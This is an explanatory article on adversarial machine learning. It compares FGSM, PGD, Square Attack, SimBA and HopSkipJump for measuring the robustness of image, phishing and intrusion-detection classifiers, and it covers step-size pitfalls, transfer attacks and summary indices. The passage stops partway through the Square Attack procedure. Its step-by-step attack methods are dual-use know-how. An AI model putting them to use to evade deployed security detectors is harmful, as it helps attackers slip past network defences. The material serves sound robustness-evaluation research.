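# FGSM, PGD, Square Attack, HopSkipJump and SimBA compared as feature-space attacks for robustness curves

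## Feature vectors, perturbation budgets and robustness curves

A robustness curve plots the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly against the largest change an attacker may make to each input. Researchers draw such curves for image classifiers, phishing filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors. They nearly always do so by running an attack algorithm and counting the inputs that are still labeled correctly, so the shape of the curve depends on the algorithm as well as on the classifier.

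Five algorithms cover most situations an attacker can be in: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), Square Attack, SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) and HopSkipJump. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library, includes all five. No standard prescribes them as a set, but they are useful together because they range from attacks that need the model's gradients to one that needs only its predicted label.

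### Inputs as lists of numbers

A classifier's input is a feature vector, a list of numbers that other code has computed from an object such as a program, a web page or a network connection. The set of all possible feature vectors is the feature space, and security researchers call the set of real objects the problem space. The two nearly coincide for images, because the pixels are the features, but they differ greatly for network traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes each flow (one exchange of packets between two machines) by 82 numbers, such as packet counts, sizes and timings. A feature-space attack changes these numbers directly, so real traffic may not be able to produce the result. Zaro reduces this problem by letting the attacker change only the 42 features that the sending machine influences.

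*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) broadly defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. The usual formal definition adds a limit on the size of the change. Given an input x with correct label y and a change δ, the altered input x + δ is adversarial if the classifier gives it any label other than y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The size is limited because a small enough change should not alter what the input really is, so y should still be the correct label.

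Measuring the size of a perturbation requires a norm. For example, if an input has three features with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the attacker adds 0.3 to the first and subtracts 0.4 from the third, the perturbation is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4).

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, here 0.4.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L0 norm is the number of features changed, here 2. (Strictly it is a count, but everyone calls it a norm.)

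An L∞ budget of 0.4 also permits δ = (0.4, 0.4, −0.4), which alters every feature and has an L2 length of 0.69. With d features, a change of L∞ size ε can have an L2 length of up to ε√d. √d is about 6.5 for Zaro's 42 features and about 55 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Budgets in different norms are therefore hard to compare without knowing the number of features.

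### What the attacker can get out of the model

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input. The loss rises as the model does worse, and the gradient gives, for each feature, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise it. An attacker with score-based access can only submit inputs and see the model's probabilities or scores, while one with decision-based access sees only the predicted label. A query budget usually limits the number of submissions under both score-based and decision-based access.

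| Attack | Access | What the attacker works from | What the attacker fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | One gradient | ε |
| PGD | White-box | A fresh gradient at every step | ε, step size, number of steps |
| Square Attack | Score-based | Scores | ε, query budget |
| SimBA | Score-based | Scores | Step per feature, query budget |
| HopSkipJump | Decision-based | Labels | Query budget; the size of the change is a result |

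An attacker who can compute gradients can also read scores, and one who can read scores can also read labels, so in principle extra access never hurts them.

Some models have no useful gradients. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or an XGBoost model, combines many decision trees. Its output is constant within small boxes of feature space and jumps at their edges, so the gradient inside each box is zero. An attacker can still use FGSM or PGD in a transfer attack, by computing the change on a substitute model and then submitting the altered input to the real target. Zaro uses a separately trained neural network as the substitute. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) treats transfer as a fourth kind of access, because it requires training data to build the substitute but no feedback from the target.

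### What ε measures

A perturbation budget such as 0.2 can be interpreted only if the feature scaling is known. Image researchers usually divide each colour value by 255, so that every feature lies between 0 and 1. A common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, then lets the attacker shift each value by up to eight brightness levels.

Tabular data rarely come with such a natural range. A common approach is to convert each feature to z-scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, scale four security datasets this way and use budgets up to ε = 0.30, or three-tenths of a standard deviation per feature. The effect of this budget depends on the feature. In their phishing data, each feature has two or three possible values. Suppose one feature is 1 for a tenth of all pages and 0 for the rest. Its standard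 deviation is 0.3, so the budget allows a move from 0 to 0.09, a value that no page can have, while switching from 0 to 1 requires a change of 3.3 standard deviations. For binary features, Carlini and colleagues suggest paying more attention to L0 than to L∞.

Zaro takes logarithms before standardising because packet counts and durations span several orders of magnitude. A step of ε then multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where σ is the standard deviation of the feature on the log scale. Across the 42 features, the median factor is 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. If a feature has that median spread and a raw value of 999, an attacker with ε = 0.2 could push it up to about 1,900 or down to about 525. The factor varies widely between features, and at ε = 0.5 the middle half of the values runs from 2.4 to 13. Zaro regards budgets up to 0.2 as plausible for someone who controls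 their own sending rate and packet sizes, and keeps 0.5 as a stress test.

Even on a shared scale, the sensible budgets depend on the dataset. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured the smallest L∞ distance between two images with different labels, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It was 0.88 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for MNIST. On the traffic signs, the same budget would let an attacker turn one real photograph into another of a different sign, so no classifier could classify both correctly under attack.

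### The curve itself

For each test input i, let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get it wrong. If the classifier is already wrong, dᵢ = 0. The robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that no change of size at most ε can get misclassified:

R(ε) = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / (number of inputs)

The robustness curve plots R(ε) against ε. It starts at the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered inputs) and never rises as ε grows, because every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

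Papers differ in what they plot on the vertical axis. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which proposed the curve under that name, plots error, so its curves rise. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also plots error and calls the result a security evaluation curve. Other papers report an attack success rate, often counting only the inputs that the classifier originally got right. In intrusion detection, the vertical axis may cover only attack traffic. Zaro reports the share of malicious flows that the detector still flags, at a threshold chosen to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless flows.

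The choice of norm can change the shape of a robustness curve as well as its horizontal scale. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, Göpfert and colleagues note that the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ in L∞ and |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ in L2, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ their Euclidean length. The ratio between the two distances is the same for every input, so switching norms only stretches the curve horizontally. With a curved boundary, the ratio can vary between inputs. To show this, they place points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. All the points become vulnerable at ε = 1 in L2, but in L∞ they become vulnerable in separate steps at smaller budgets.

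### Why a measured curve sits too high

Evaluators usually can't compute dᵢ exactly for a large model, so they use the size of the harmful change an attack finds. If an attack finds a harmful change of size 0.12, dᵢ is at most 0.12. If it finds nothing, there may be no such change, or the search may have been poor. The measured distance is therefore equal to dᵢ or larger, and the measured curve lies on or above the ideal curve. A better attack can only lower the measured curve. Zaro accordingly describes the lowest detection rate among the attacks in the study as a worst case over those attacks, not as a certified bound.

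An easy way to improve the estimate is therefore to run several attacks and keep, for each input, the smallest harmful change that any of them found. The combined curve lies on or below every single-attack curve, but it cannot drop below the ideal one because each distance is still at least dᵢ. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the combined result the attack frontier and builds its evaluations of image classifiers around approximating it.

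The minimum has to be taken separately for each input. Suppose attack A breaks inputs 1 to 4 out of ten and attack B breaks inputs 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 60%, so the lower of the two averages is also 60%. But only inputs 7 to 10 withstood both attacks, so the better estimate is 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this per-example figure. Zaro's score instead takes the lowest average detection rate, which is simpler but somewhat overstates the detector's robustness. Both methods require all the attacks to use the same norm and restrictions. An L2 distance from HopSkipJump cannot go into the same minimum as an L∞ distance from PGD until both perturbations are measured in one norm.

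### Two ways to draw it

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into two families, and the family determines how much work a robustness curve takes. Fixed-budget attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Square Attack, search for the most harmful change within a given budget ε. One run shows only whether the attack succeeds on each input at that budget, so the direct way to get a curve is to run the attack separately at each of several budgets. Rajhans and Khawarey use ten budgets from 0 to 0.30.

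Carlini and colleagues point out that a binary search on ε for each input saves runs. If an attack succeeds at 0.5, the search tests 0.25 next, then 0.125 or 0.375 depending on the result. Six halvings locate the threshold to within 0.008, whereas an equally fine grid would take more than sixty runs. The search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget would also succeed at every larger one, but real attacks sometimes don't. An evaluator using a grid can correct for this afterwards by carrying successes forward, because a successful perturbation found at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10.

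A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest harmful change and returns its size. HopSkipJump is the one example among the five. Here a single run per input yields the whole curve: collect the distances, sort them, and count how many exceed each ε. Say that ten inputs have smallest harmful changes of 0 (already wrong), 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The robust accuracy drops at each of those values and stays flat in between:

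| ε | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 9/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

At ε = 0.1, five of the ten distances are larger than the budget, so robust accuracy is 5/10. The same results give an attack success rate of 4/9, or 44%, because the attack succeeds on four of the nine inputs that were classified correctly before the attack.

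Scionis and colleagues compared their minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, a widely used fixed-budget bundle of four attacks that includes Square Attack. AutoAttack returns no distances, so they had to run it at ten budgets for each model and join the points with straight lines.

### One number for the whole curve

It is tempting to boil the curve down to its average height. Rajhans and Khawarey do so with a Robustness Index, which they had introduced earlier the same year in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*:

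RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with the integral running from 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at budget ε. The index lies between 0 and 1, and for a given attack a higher value means a more robust model. For a given model, a lower value means a stronger attack. (On a curve of errors, such as that of Gupta and colleagues, the smaller area belongs to the more robust model.)

The index averages the inputs' distances, each capped at ε_max, and divides the result by ε_max. This is because each input counts as robust until ε reaches its distance, so it adds that distance to the area under the curve, up to ε_max. For the ten inputs above and ε_max = 0.3, the contributions add up to 1.27, so RI = 1.27 / (10 × 0.3) = 0.42. Running a fixed-budget attack only at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and interpolating linearly between the results would have given 0.40.

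For the same classifier and the same ten inputs, RI is 0.70 with ε_max = 0.1 and 0.29 with ε_max = 0.5. Rajhans and Khawarey warn that their RI values are comparable only at the same ε_max. The norm and feature scaling must also match.

Even with the same ε_max, RI can hide differences between classifiers whose robustness curves cross. Suppose classifier P keeps 60% accuracy at every budget up to 0.5, while classifier Q keeps 100% up to 0.18 and then drops to zero. With ε_max = 0.3, both have an RI of 0.60, but Q is 40 percentage points more accurate than P at ε = 0.1 and has zero accuracy at ε = 0.2. Changing ε_max also changes the ranking. Q has the higher RI when ε_max is 0.2 (0.90 to 0.60), but P does when it is 0.5 (0.60 to 0.36).

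The robustness curves of trained models also cross, though less dramatically. Risse and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained with different defences against attack. At ε = 1/255, a model trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) had 62% robust accuracy, while one trained with a provable robust loss had 57%. The second model was ahead at 4/255, by 43% to 32%, and at 8/255, by 27% to 8%. Dong and colleagues likewise found that two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD-AT and TRADES, swap ranks somewhere between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.15.

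Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first wins at every budget in one set and the second wins at every budget in the other. The construction places one classifier's threshold to the left on a line and the other's to the right, with clusters of points beyond each. As ε grows, it reaches clusters on alternating sides, and each cluster lowers the accuracy of only the classifier with the nearer threshold. A ranking at one budget therefore does not guarantee the same ranking at any other budget. Yet of 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness from 2019 and 2020 that they checked, 12 reported results for only one budget.

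The area also mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy at every budget has an RI of 0.90, and so does one whose accuracy falls linearly from 100% to 80% as the budget grows. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the area cannot fairly compare models with different clean accuracy. The index is convenient for tables, but the curve should appear next to it, and someone who knows which budgets are realistic should read the curve at those budgets.

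### The other axis: queries

Robust accuracy depends on how long the attacker searches as well as on ε. Dong and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against the number of iterations or model queries at a fixed ε, in addition to the usual curve of accuracy against ε. For CIFAR-10 they fix ε at 8/255 in L∞ or 1.0 in L2 and let the score-based attacks make up to 20,000 queries per image. They argue that two models may both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100, and the usual curve alone would not show the difference.

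For black-box attacks, the second curve also shows whether the first is reliable. If accuracy is still dropping at the last query, the height of the budget curve depends on when the evaluator stopped the attack. Query budgets in the literature vary enormously. Rajhans and Khawarey give Square Attack 150 queries per input, less than a hundredth of what Dong and colleagues allow their score-based attacks, while Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 queries not unusual for a black-box attack. FGSM takes a single step, so it contributes only one point to the second curve.

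### How many inputs

Measured robust accuracy is a sample proportion, so it has sampling error. With n inputs and a true value p, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Rajhans and Khawarey use 300 inputs for most of their black-box attacks and 120 for HopSkipJump, which needs many queries. At 50% accuracy, those sample sizes give margins of about ±6 and ±9 percentage points. If the two samples were independent, the Square Attack and HopSkipJump curves would have to differ by about 11 points at a given budget for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 inputs, as in Scionis and colleagues, the margin for one curve shrinks to about ±3 points.

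Testing more inputs does not reduce the gap between the measured curve and the ideal one. A weak attack run on a million inputs gives a precise estimate of robust accuracy that is still too high.

Testing all the attacks on the same inputs makes it much easier to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose two attacks run on the same 300 inputs, and the second breaks everything the first does plus 15 more. The 5-point gap is within a margin of ±6, but all 15 inputs on which the attacks disagree favor the second. If the two were equally strong, a split this one-sided would be as likely as 15 coin tosses all landing on the same side, which happens about once in 16,000 tries. Zaro uses a paired test of this kind, the exact McNemar test, to compare detection of the same flows before and after an attack.

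## What FGSM and PGD do at a given strength

FGSM and PGD both try to raise the model's loss as much as possible within a budget ε. FGSM computes one gradient and takes a single step to the edge of the budget, while PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. If the loss is linear in the input and PGD's step size is sensible, both end at the same point, so a difference between their robustness curves comes from either the curvature of the loss or the settings.

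### Deriving FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM to support an argument that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. The method starts from a linear approximation of the loss L around the input x. If g is the gradient at x, then for a small change δ

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative, and either way it adds ε|gᵢ|. The best change under the approximation is therefore

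δ = ε · sign(g), which raises the linear loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

For example, if g = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, then δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the loss rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. The step depends only on the signs of the gradient, so a feature with a gradient of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 2. FGSM therefore normally changes every feature.

Tiny changes can do so much damage because their effects add up across features, as the sum in this formula shows. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n weights of average size m, an attacker can shift its output by εmn without changing any feature by more than ε. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out. For weights of similar size, they shift the output by only about εm√n, so the FGSM direction shifts it roughly √n times as far. This advantage is much larger for a CIFAR-10 image than for a network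 flow with 42 features.

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of FGSM's adversarial examples, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4%.

The L2 version follows from the same approximation. Here the attacker has a total length to spend, and the dot product g·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which raises the linear loss by ε‖g‖₂

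For the gradient above, ε = 0.1 gives δ = (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) and a rise of 0.23. Each feature now moves in proportion to its gradient. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as Fast Gradient L2.

### The case where FGSM is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst case. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b. The classifier is right when the margin y(w·x + b) is positive. FGSM reduces the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, the most that any change within the budget can. This also maximises the logistic loss, even though the loss is curved, because it always rises as the margin shrinks.

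The prediction therefore flips as soon as ε exceeds the L∞ distance from x to the decision boundary, so the FGSM curve of such a classifier is the ideal robustness curve. The curve can also be very steep. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25.

With three or more classes, FGSM can miss the worst case even if the model is linear. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is a sum over the wrong classes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The sign of this gradient may not match the best direction towards any one wrong class. An exact attack would have to try each wrong class in turn.

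### What curvature does to the FGSM curve

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. The scores of such a network are linear within each of many small regions of feature space, and the gradient at x describes only the region that contains x. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along straight lines. It found that an input and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and that the network was considerably less linear along the line between them than along a line in a random direction. The paper argues that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

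That conclusion seems somewhat too strong when applied to the attack. A path can cross many regions while the slope changes little between them. When Goodfellow and colleagues traced the scores of one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction, the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range of ε. But this isn't guaranteed for other inputs or models, and FGSM doesn't check whether it holds.

All the FGSM examples for one input lie on a single ray from x, and at each budget ε the attack tests only the point at distance ε. Suppose the classifier is wrong on this ray between 0.04 and 0.12 and right everywhere else on it. FGSM then succeeds at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10 but fails at ε = 0.20, because the point it tests is past the interval. If enough inputs behave like this, measured accuracy rises as the budget grows, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat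 any fall in attack success at a larger budget as a sign that the attack is flawed.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) ran five gradient-based attacks on eleven tabular datasets. Against one transformer model trained on breast cancer data, attack success sometimes fell as ε increased.

A milder symptom is a curve that stays level. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier, using pixel values from 0 to 255. FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then barely changed until ε = 32 and approached zero only at ε = 128. They suggest the late decline came from the amount of noise, which by then made the pictures unrecognisable to people too.

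An FGSM curve can even imply robustness that is impossible. If features lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an earlier paper nonetheless reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7.

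### PGD step by step

Mądry and colleagues arrived at PGD through training. They define a robust model as the solution of a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximise over δ in S the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters and S for the set of allowed changes, such as all δ with L∞ size at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the altered inputs that the inner step produces. FGSM solves the inner problem crudely with one step, and PGD solves it with many.

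An L∞ attack on one input runs as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point with every feature within ε of its original value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by α, the step size, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any feature that is now more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearer limit, and any feature outside its valid range (such as 0 to 1 for pixels) goes back to the end of that range.
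5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are done.
6. If the computing budget allows, restart from other random points and count the input as broken if any run succeeds.

For L2, the attacker steps along the normalised gradient instead of its signs. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can reverse a feature's direction when the gradient changes sign. For example, suppose PGD starts at x with two features, ε = 0.10, α = 0.04 and K = 4. The loss always rises with the first feature, so its displacement grows from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.10, where the projection holds it for the last step. The second feature's gradient is positive at x but negative after the first step, so its displacement goes 0.04, 0, −0.04, −0.08. FGSM would have moved both features by +0.10, which is the wrong direction for the second.

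Without the random start, PGD is the basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues proposed a year earlier. The paper *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists BIM as a special case of PGD. With K = 1, α = ε and no random start, PGD is FGSM.

PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but not the highest in the allowed set. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better maxima than PGD.

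The experiment can't rule out a rare, much higher maximum that all the runs missed. Longer searches also lowered accuracy somewhat further. Their defended MNIST model kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, 93.2% under one 40-step PGD run, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

### How far PGD can reach

Each step moves a feature by at most α, so K steps move it by at most Kα, and the projection limits the total to ε. Without a random start, the final change therefore satisfies

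|δᵢ| ≤ min(ε, Kα) for every feature i

If an evaluator keeps α and K fixed while raising ε, the projection has no effect once ε exceeds Kα. The attack then returns the same altered input at every larger budget, so the measured robustness curve becomes exactly horizontal.

Suppose that the ten inputs in the earlier example of a robustness curve belong to a two-class linear classifier. With K = 10 and α = 0.01, PGD can move each feature by at most 0.10:

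| ε | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change PGD can make to a feature | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy under FGSM (exact here) | 6/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 6/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |

At ε = 0.3, PGD uses only a third of the perturbation budget and makes the classifier look five times as robust as it is. Rajhans and Khawarey used the same K and α with budgets up to 0.30, and their PGD was weaker than FGSM.

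The remedy is to scale α with ε. Kurakin and colleagues did something equivalent in 2016 by keeping the step at one brightness level and increasing the number of steps with the budget, so that the attack could reach the edge of the ε-ball. In their later paper, Rajhans and Khawarey recommend α = ε/K, and He and colleagues follow the same rule with K = 10.

Under this rule, PGD's ten steps add up to a total reach of exactly ε, so a feature gets to its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign is wrong at one step, the feature ends at 0.8ε. A random start weakens the attack further, because a feature that starts at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach the opposite limit. On a linear model, PGD with a random start and α = ε/K moves features by only 0.75ε on average in the harmful direction, so it is weaker than FGSM even though the step size scales with ε. Setting α = 2ε/K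 lets every feature reach either limit from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues chose values in between. They used 40 steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3 on MNIST, which gives a reach of 1.3ε, and 7 steps of 2 for ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 (in brightness levels), which gives 1.75ε.

Steps can also be too large. If α is at least 2ε, each step moves every feature with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits, so the search visits only corners of the allowed box. An evaluator who fixes α = 0.05 and draws a curve from ε = 0.01 to 0.30 will have this problem at the left end.

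To catch insufficient reach, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations, K, and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. Doubling K also doubles Kα, so an attack that was falling short will improve noticeably.

### What Auto-PGD automates

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) replaced the fixed step size with one that adapts to the attack's progress. Their method, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, which are large enough to cross the ε-ball. The step size can then change at checkpoints that get closer together during the run. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

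At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, Auto-PGD continues from the best point found so far. It therefore explores the whole allowed set with large steps first, then refines the best point with smaller ones. It also adds momentum by making each move 75% the new projected step and 25% a repeat of the previous move. The user chooses only ε and the number of iterations.

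Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 defended image classifiers. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but average robust accuracy was only slightly lower under Auto-PGD (54.0%) than under the version of PGD that was most often strongest (54.8%). Auto-PGD lost mostly on models that masked their gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

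Changing the loss made a bigger difference. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer may round it to zero. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), computed from the model's raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities:

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

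Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the DLR loss unchanged, so high confidence alone doesn't flatten the loss. With DLR, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 48.5%, more than five points below its result with cross-entropy. But the formula needs a third class, so it is undefined for detectors that only distinguish harmful from harmless inputs.

### Models without usable gradients

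FGSM and PGD both assume white-box access and a model whose output changes smoothly enough to give a useful gradient. A tree ensemble fails the second condition even if the attacker has the complete model. For example, a single tree might label an input harmful if one feature is above 0.50. For an input at 0.52, lowering the feature by 0.03 changes the label, but the gradient there is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged at every ε, and PGD with a random start returns its starting point. The resulting curve would show the classifier's accuracy on clean or noisy inputs and would not measure its robustness.

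A transfer attack gets round this by using the gradients of a differentiable substitute. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this can work because the change only has to point in broadly the same direction as the target's gradient, provided ε is large enough. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one model often harms another.

For linear models, we can calculate how much strength a transferred attack loses. Let the target have weights w and the substitute weights v. A transferred FGSM step reduces the target's margin by ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over the features where v and w have the same sign, minus ε times the sum where they differ. If the signs agree on features that carry a share q of the total absolute weight, the reduction is (2q − 1)ε‖w‖₁. With q = 0.8, the attack has 60% of its white-box effect. It then needs a budget 1.67 times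 as large to change the prediction for any given input, so the measured curve is the true one stretched horizontally by that factor. With q = 0.5, the attack has no effect.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much PGD weakens when it is computed on a substitute neural network. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.0% under a seven-step white-box PGD attack. Accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the same attack on a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost the clean accuracy, when they used a copy trained without any defence. Carlini and colleagues accordingly recommend a substitute as similar to the target as possible. A neural network can only roughly match a tree ensemble, because trees split on one feature at a time and their output changes in jumps.

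A strong attack computed on a good substitute model can reduce accuracy more than a weak attack computed on the target itself. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, white-box FGSM reduced accuracy to 32.7%, while PGD examples computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 0.0%.

### Reading the gap between the two curves

At very small budgets, the loss of a differentiable model is close to linear, so the FGSM and PGD curves nearly coincide. If the PGD curve drops below the FGSM curve as the budget grows, the gradient at x no longer approximates the loss well across the allowed set. The budget at which the curves separate roughly indicates how far from x the linear approximation holds.

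The size of the gap does not measure robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples has the largest gap and no robustness. It was also more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is a warning sign. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network learned to recognise. The PGD-trained network has the smallest gap and is the most robust of the three, but a small gap doesn't prove robustness. For example, a two-class linear classifier has no gap, but small changes may still fool it on nearly every input.

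He et al. found nearly identical curves for FGSM, BIM and PGD on several of their tabular datasets, and suggest that FGSM may be sufficient there. This is plausible if those models are close to linear within the budgets tested. But the iterative attacks' steps added up to no more than the budget, so a larger step size might have produced curves that differed from FGSM's.

A PGD curve above the FGSM curve usually indicates a mistake in the attack, and Carlini and colleagues advise checking the iterative attack whenever a single-step attack beats it. If PGD's K steps of size α are too short to reach the full budget, its curve stays at or below the FGSM curve up to about ε = Kα, then goes flat while the FGSM curve keeps falling and crosses it. FGSM can also beat a sound iterative attack at very large budgets. In the ImageNet experiment of Kurakin and colleagues, the iterative attack was stronger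 only below ε = 48, although its number of steps grew with ε. Beyond that, FGSM destroyed the image with noise, while the iterative attack made finer changes and stopped improving. Even with good settings, PGD may get stuck on a few inputs that FGSM breaks, so FGSM is still worth including in a per-input minimum.

If the FGSM and PGD curves agree closely, that is weak evidence that either is correct, because both attacks depend on the same gradients. If those gradients are zero or misleading, both curves stay high.

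## What Square Attack and SimBA do with the model's scores

Square Attack and SimBA each make a random change to the input, query the model, and keep the change only if the scores move in the attacker's favour. They don't use gradients, so they can run directly on a tree ensemble, and a zero or misleading gradient doesn't stop them. But they only work if the changes they try affect the scores.

Square Attack and SimBA differ mainly in how much they change at once. Square Attack puts nearly every feature at the edge of the perturbation budget before its first query, then flips groups of features from one edge to the other. SimBA starts from the original input and adds one small change at a time.

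### Square Attack line by line

Square Attack is a form of random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963: propose a random update, keep it if the objective improves, and otherwise try another. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed updates that suit image classifiers. The L∞ version attacks one image as follows:

1. Use the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong.
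2. Give each column of pixels a change of +ε or −ε, drawn at random for each colour channel. This covers the image in vertical stripes one pixel wide. Query the model and record the loss.
3. Look up the current side length h in a schedule, and place an h × h square at a random position.
4. For each colour channel, draw +2ε or −2ε and add it to every value in the square.
5. Clip the result, so that no value is more than ε from its original or outside the valid range.
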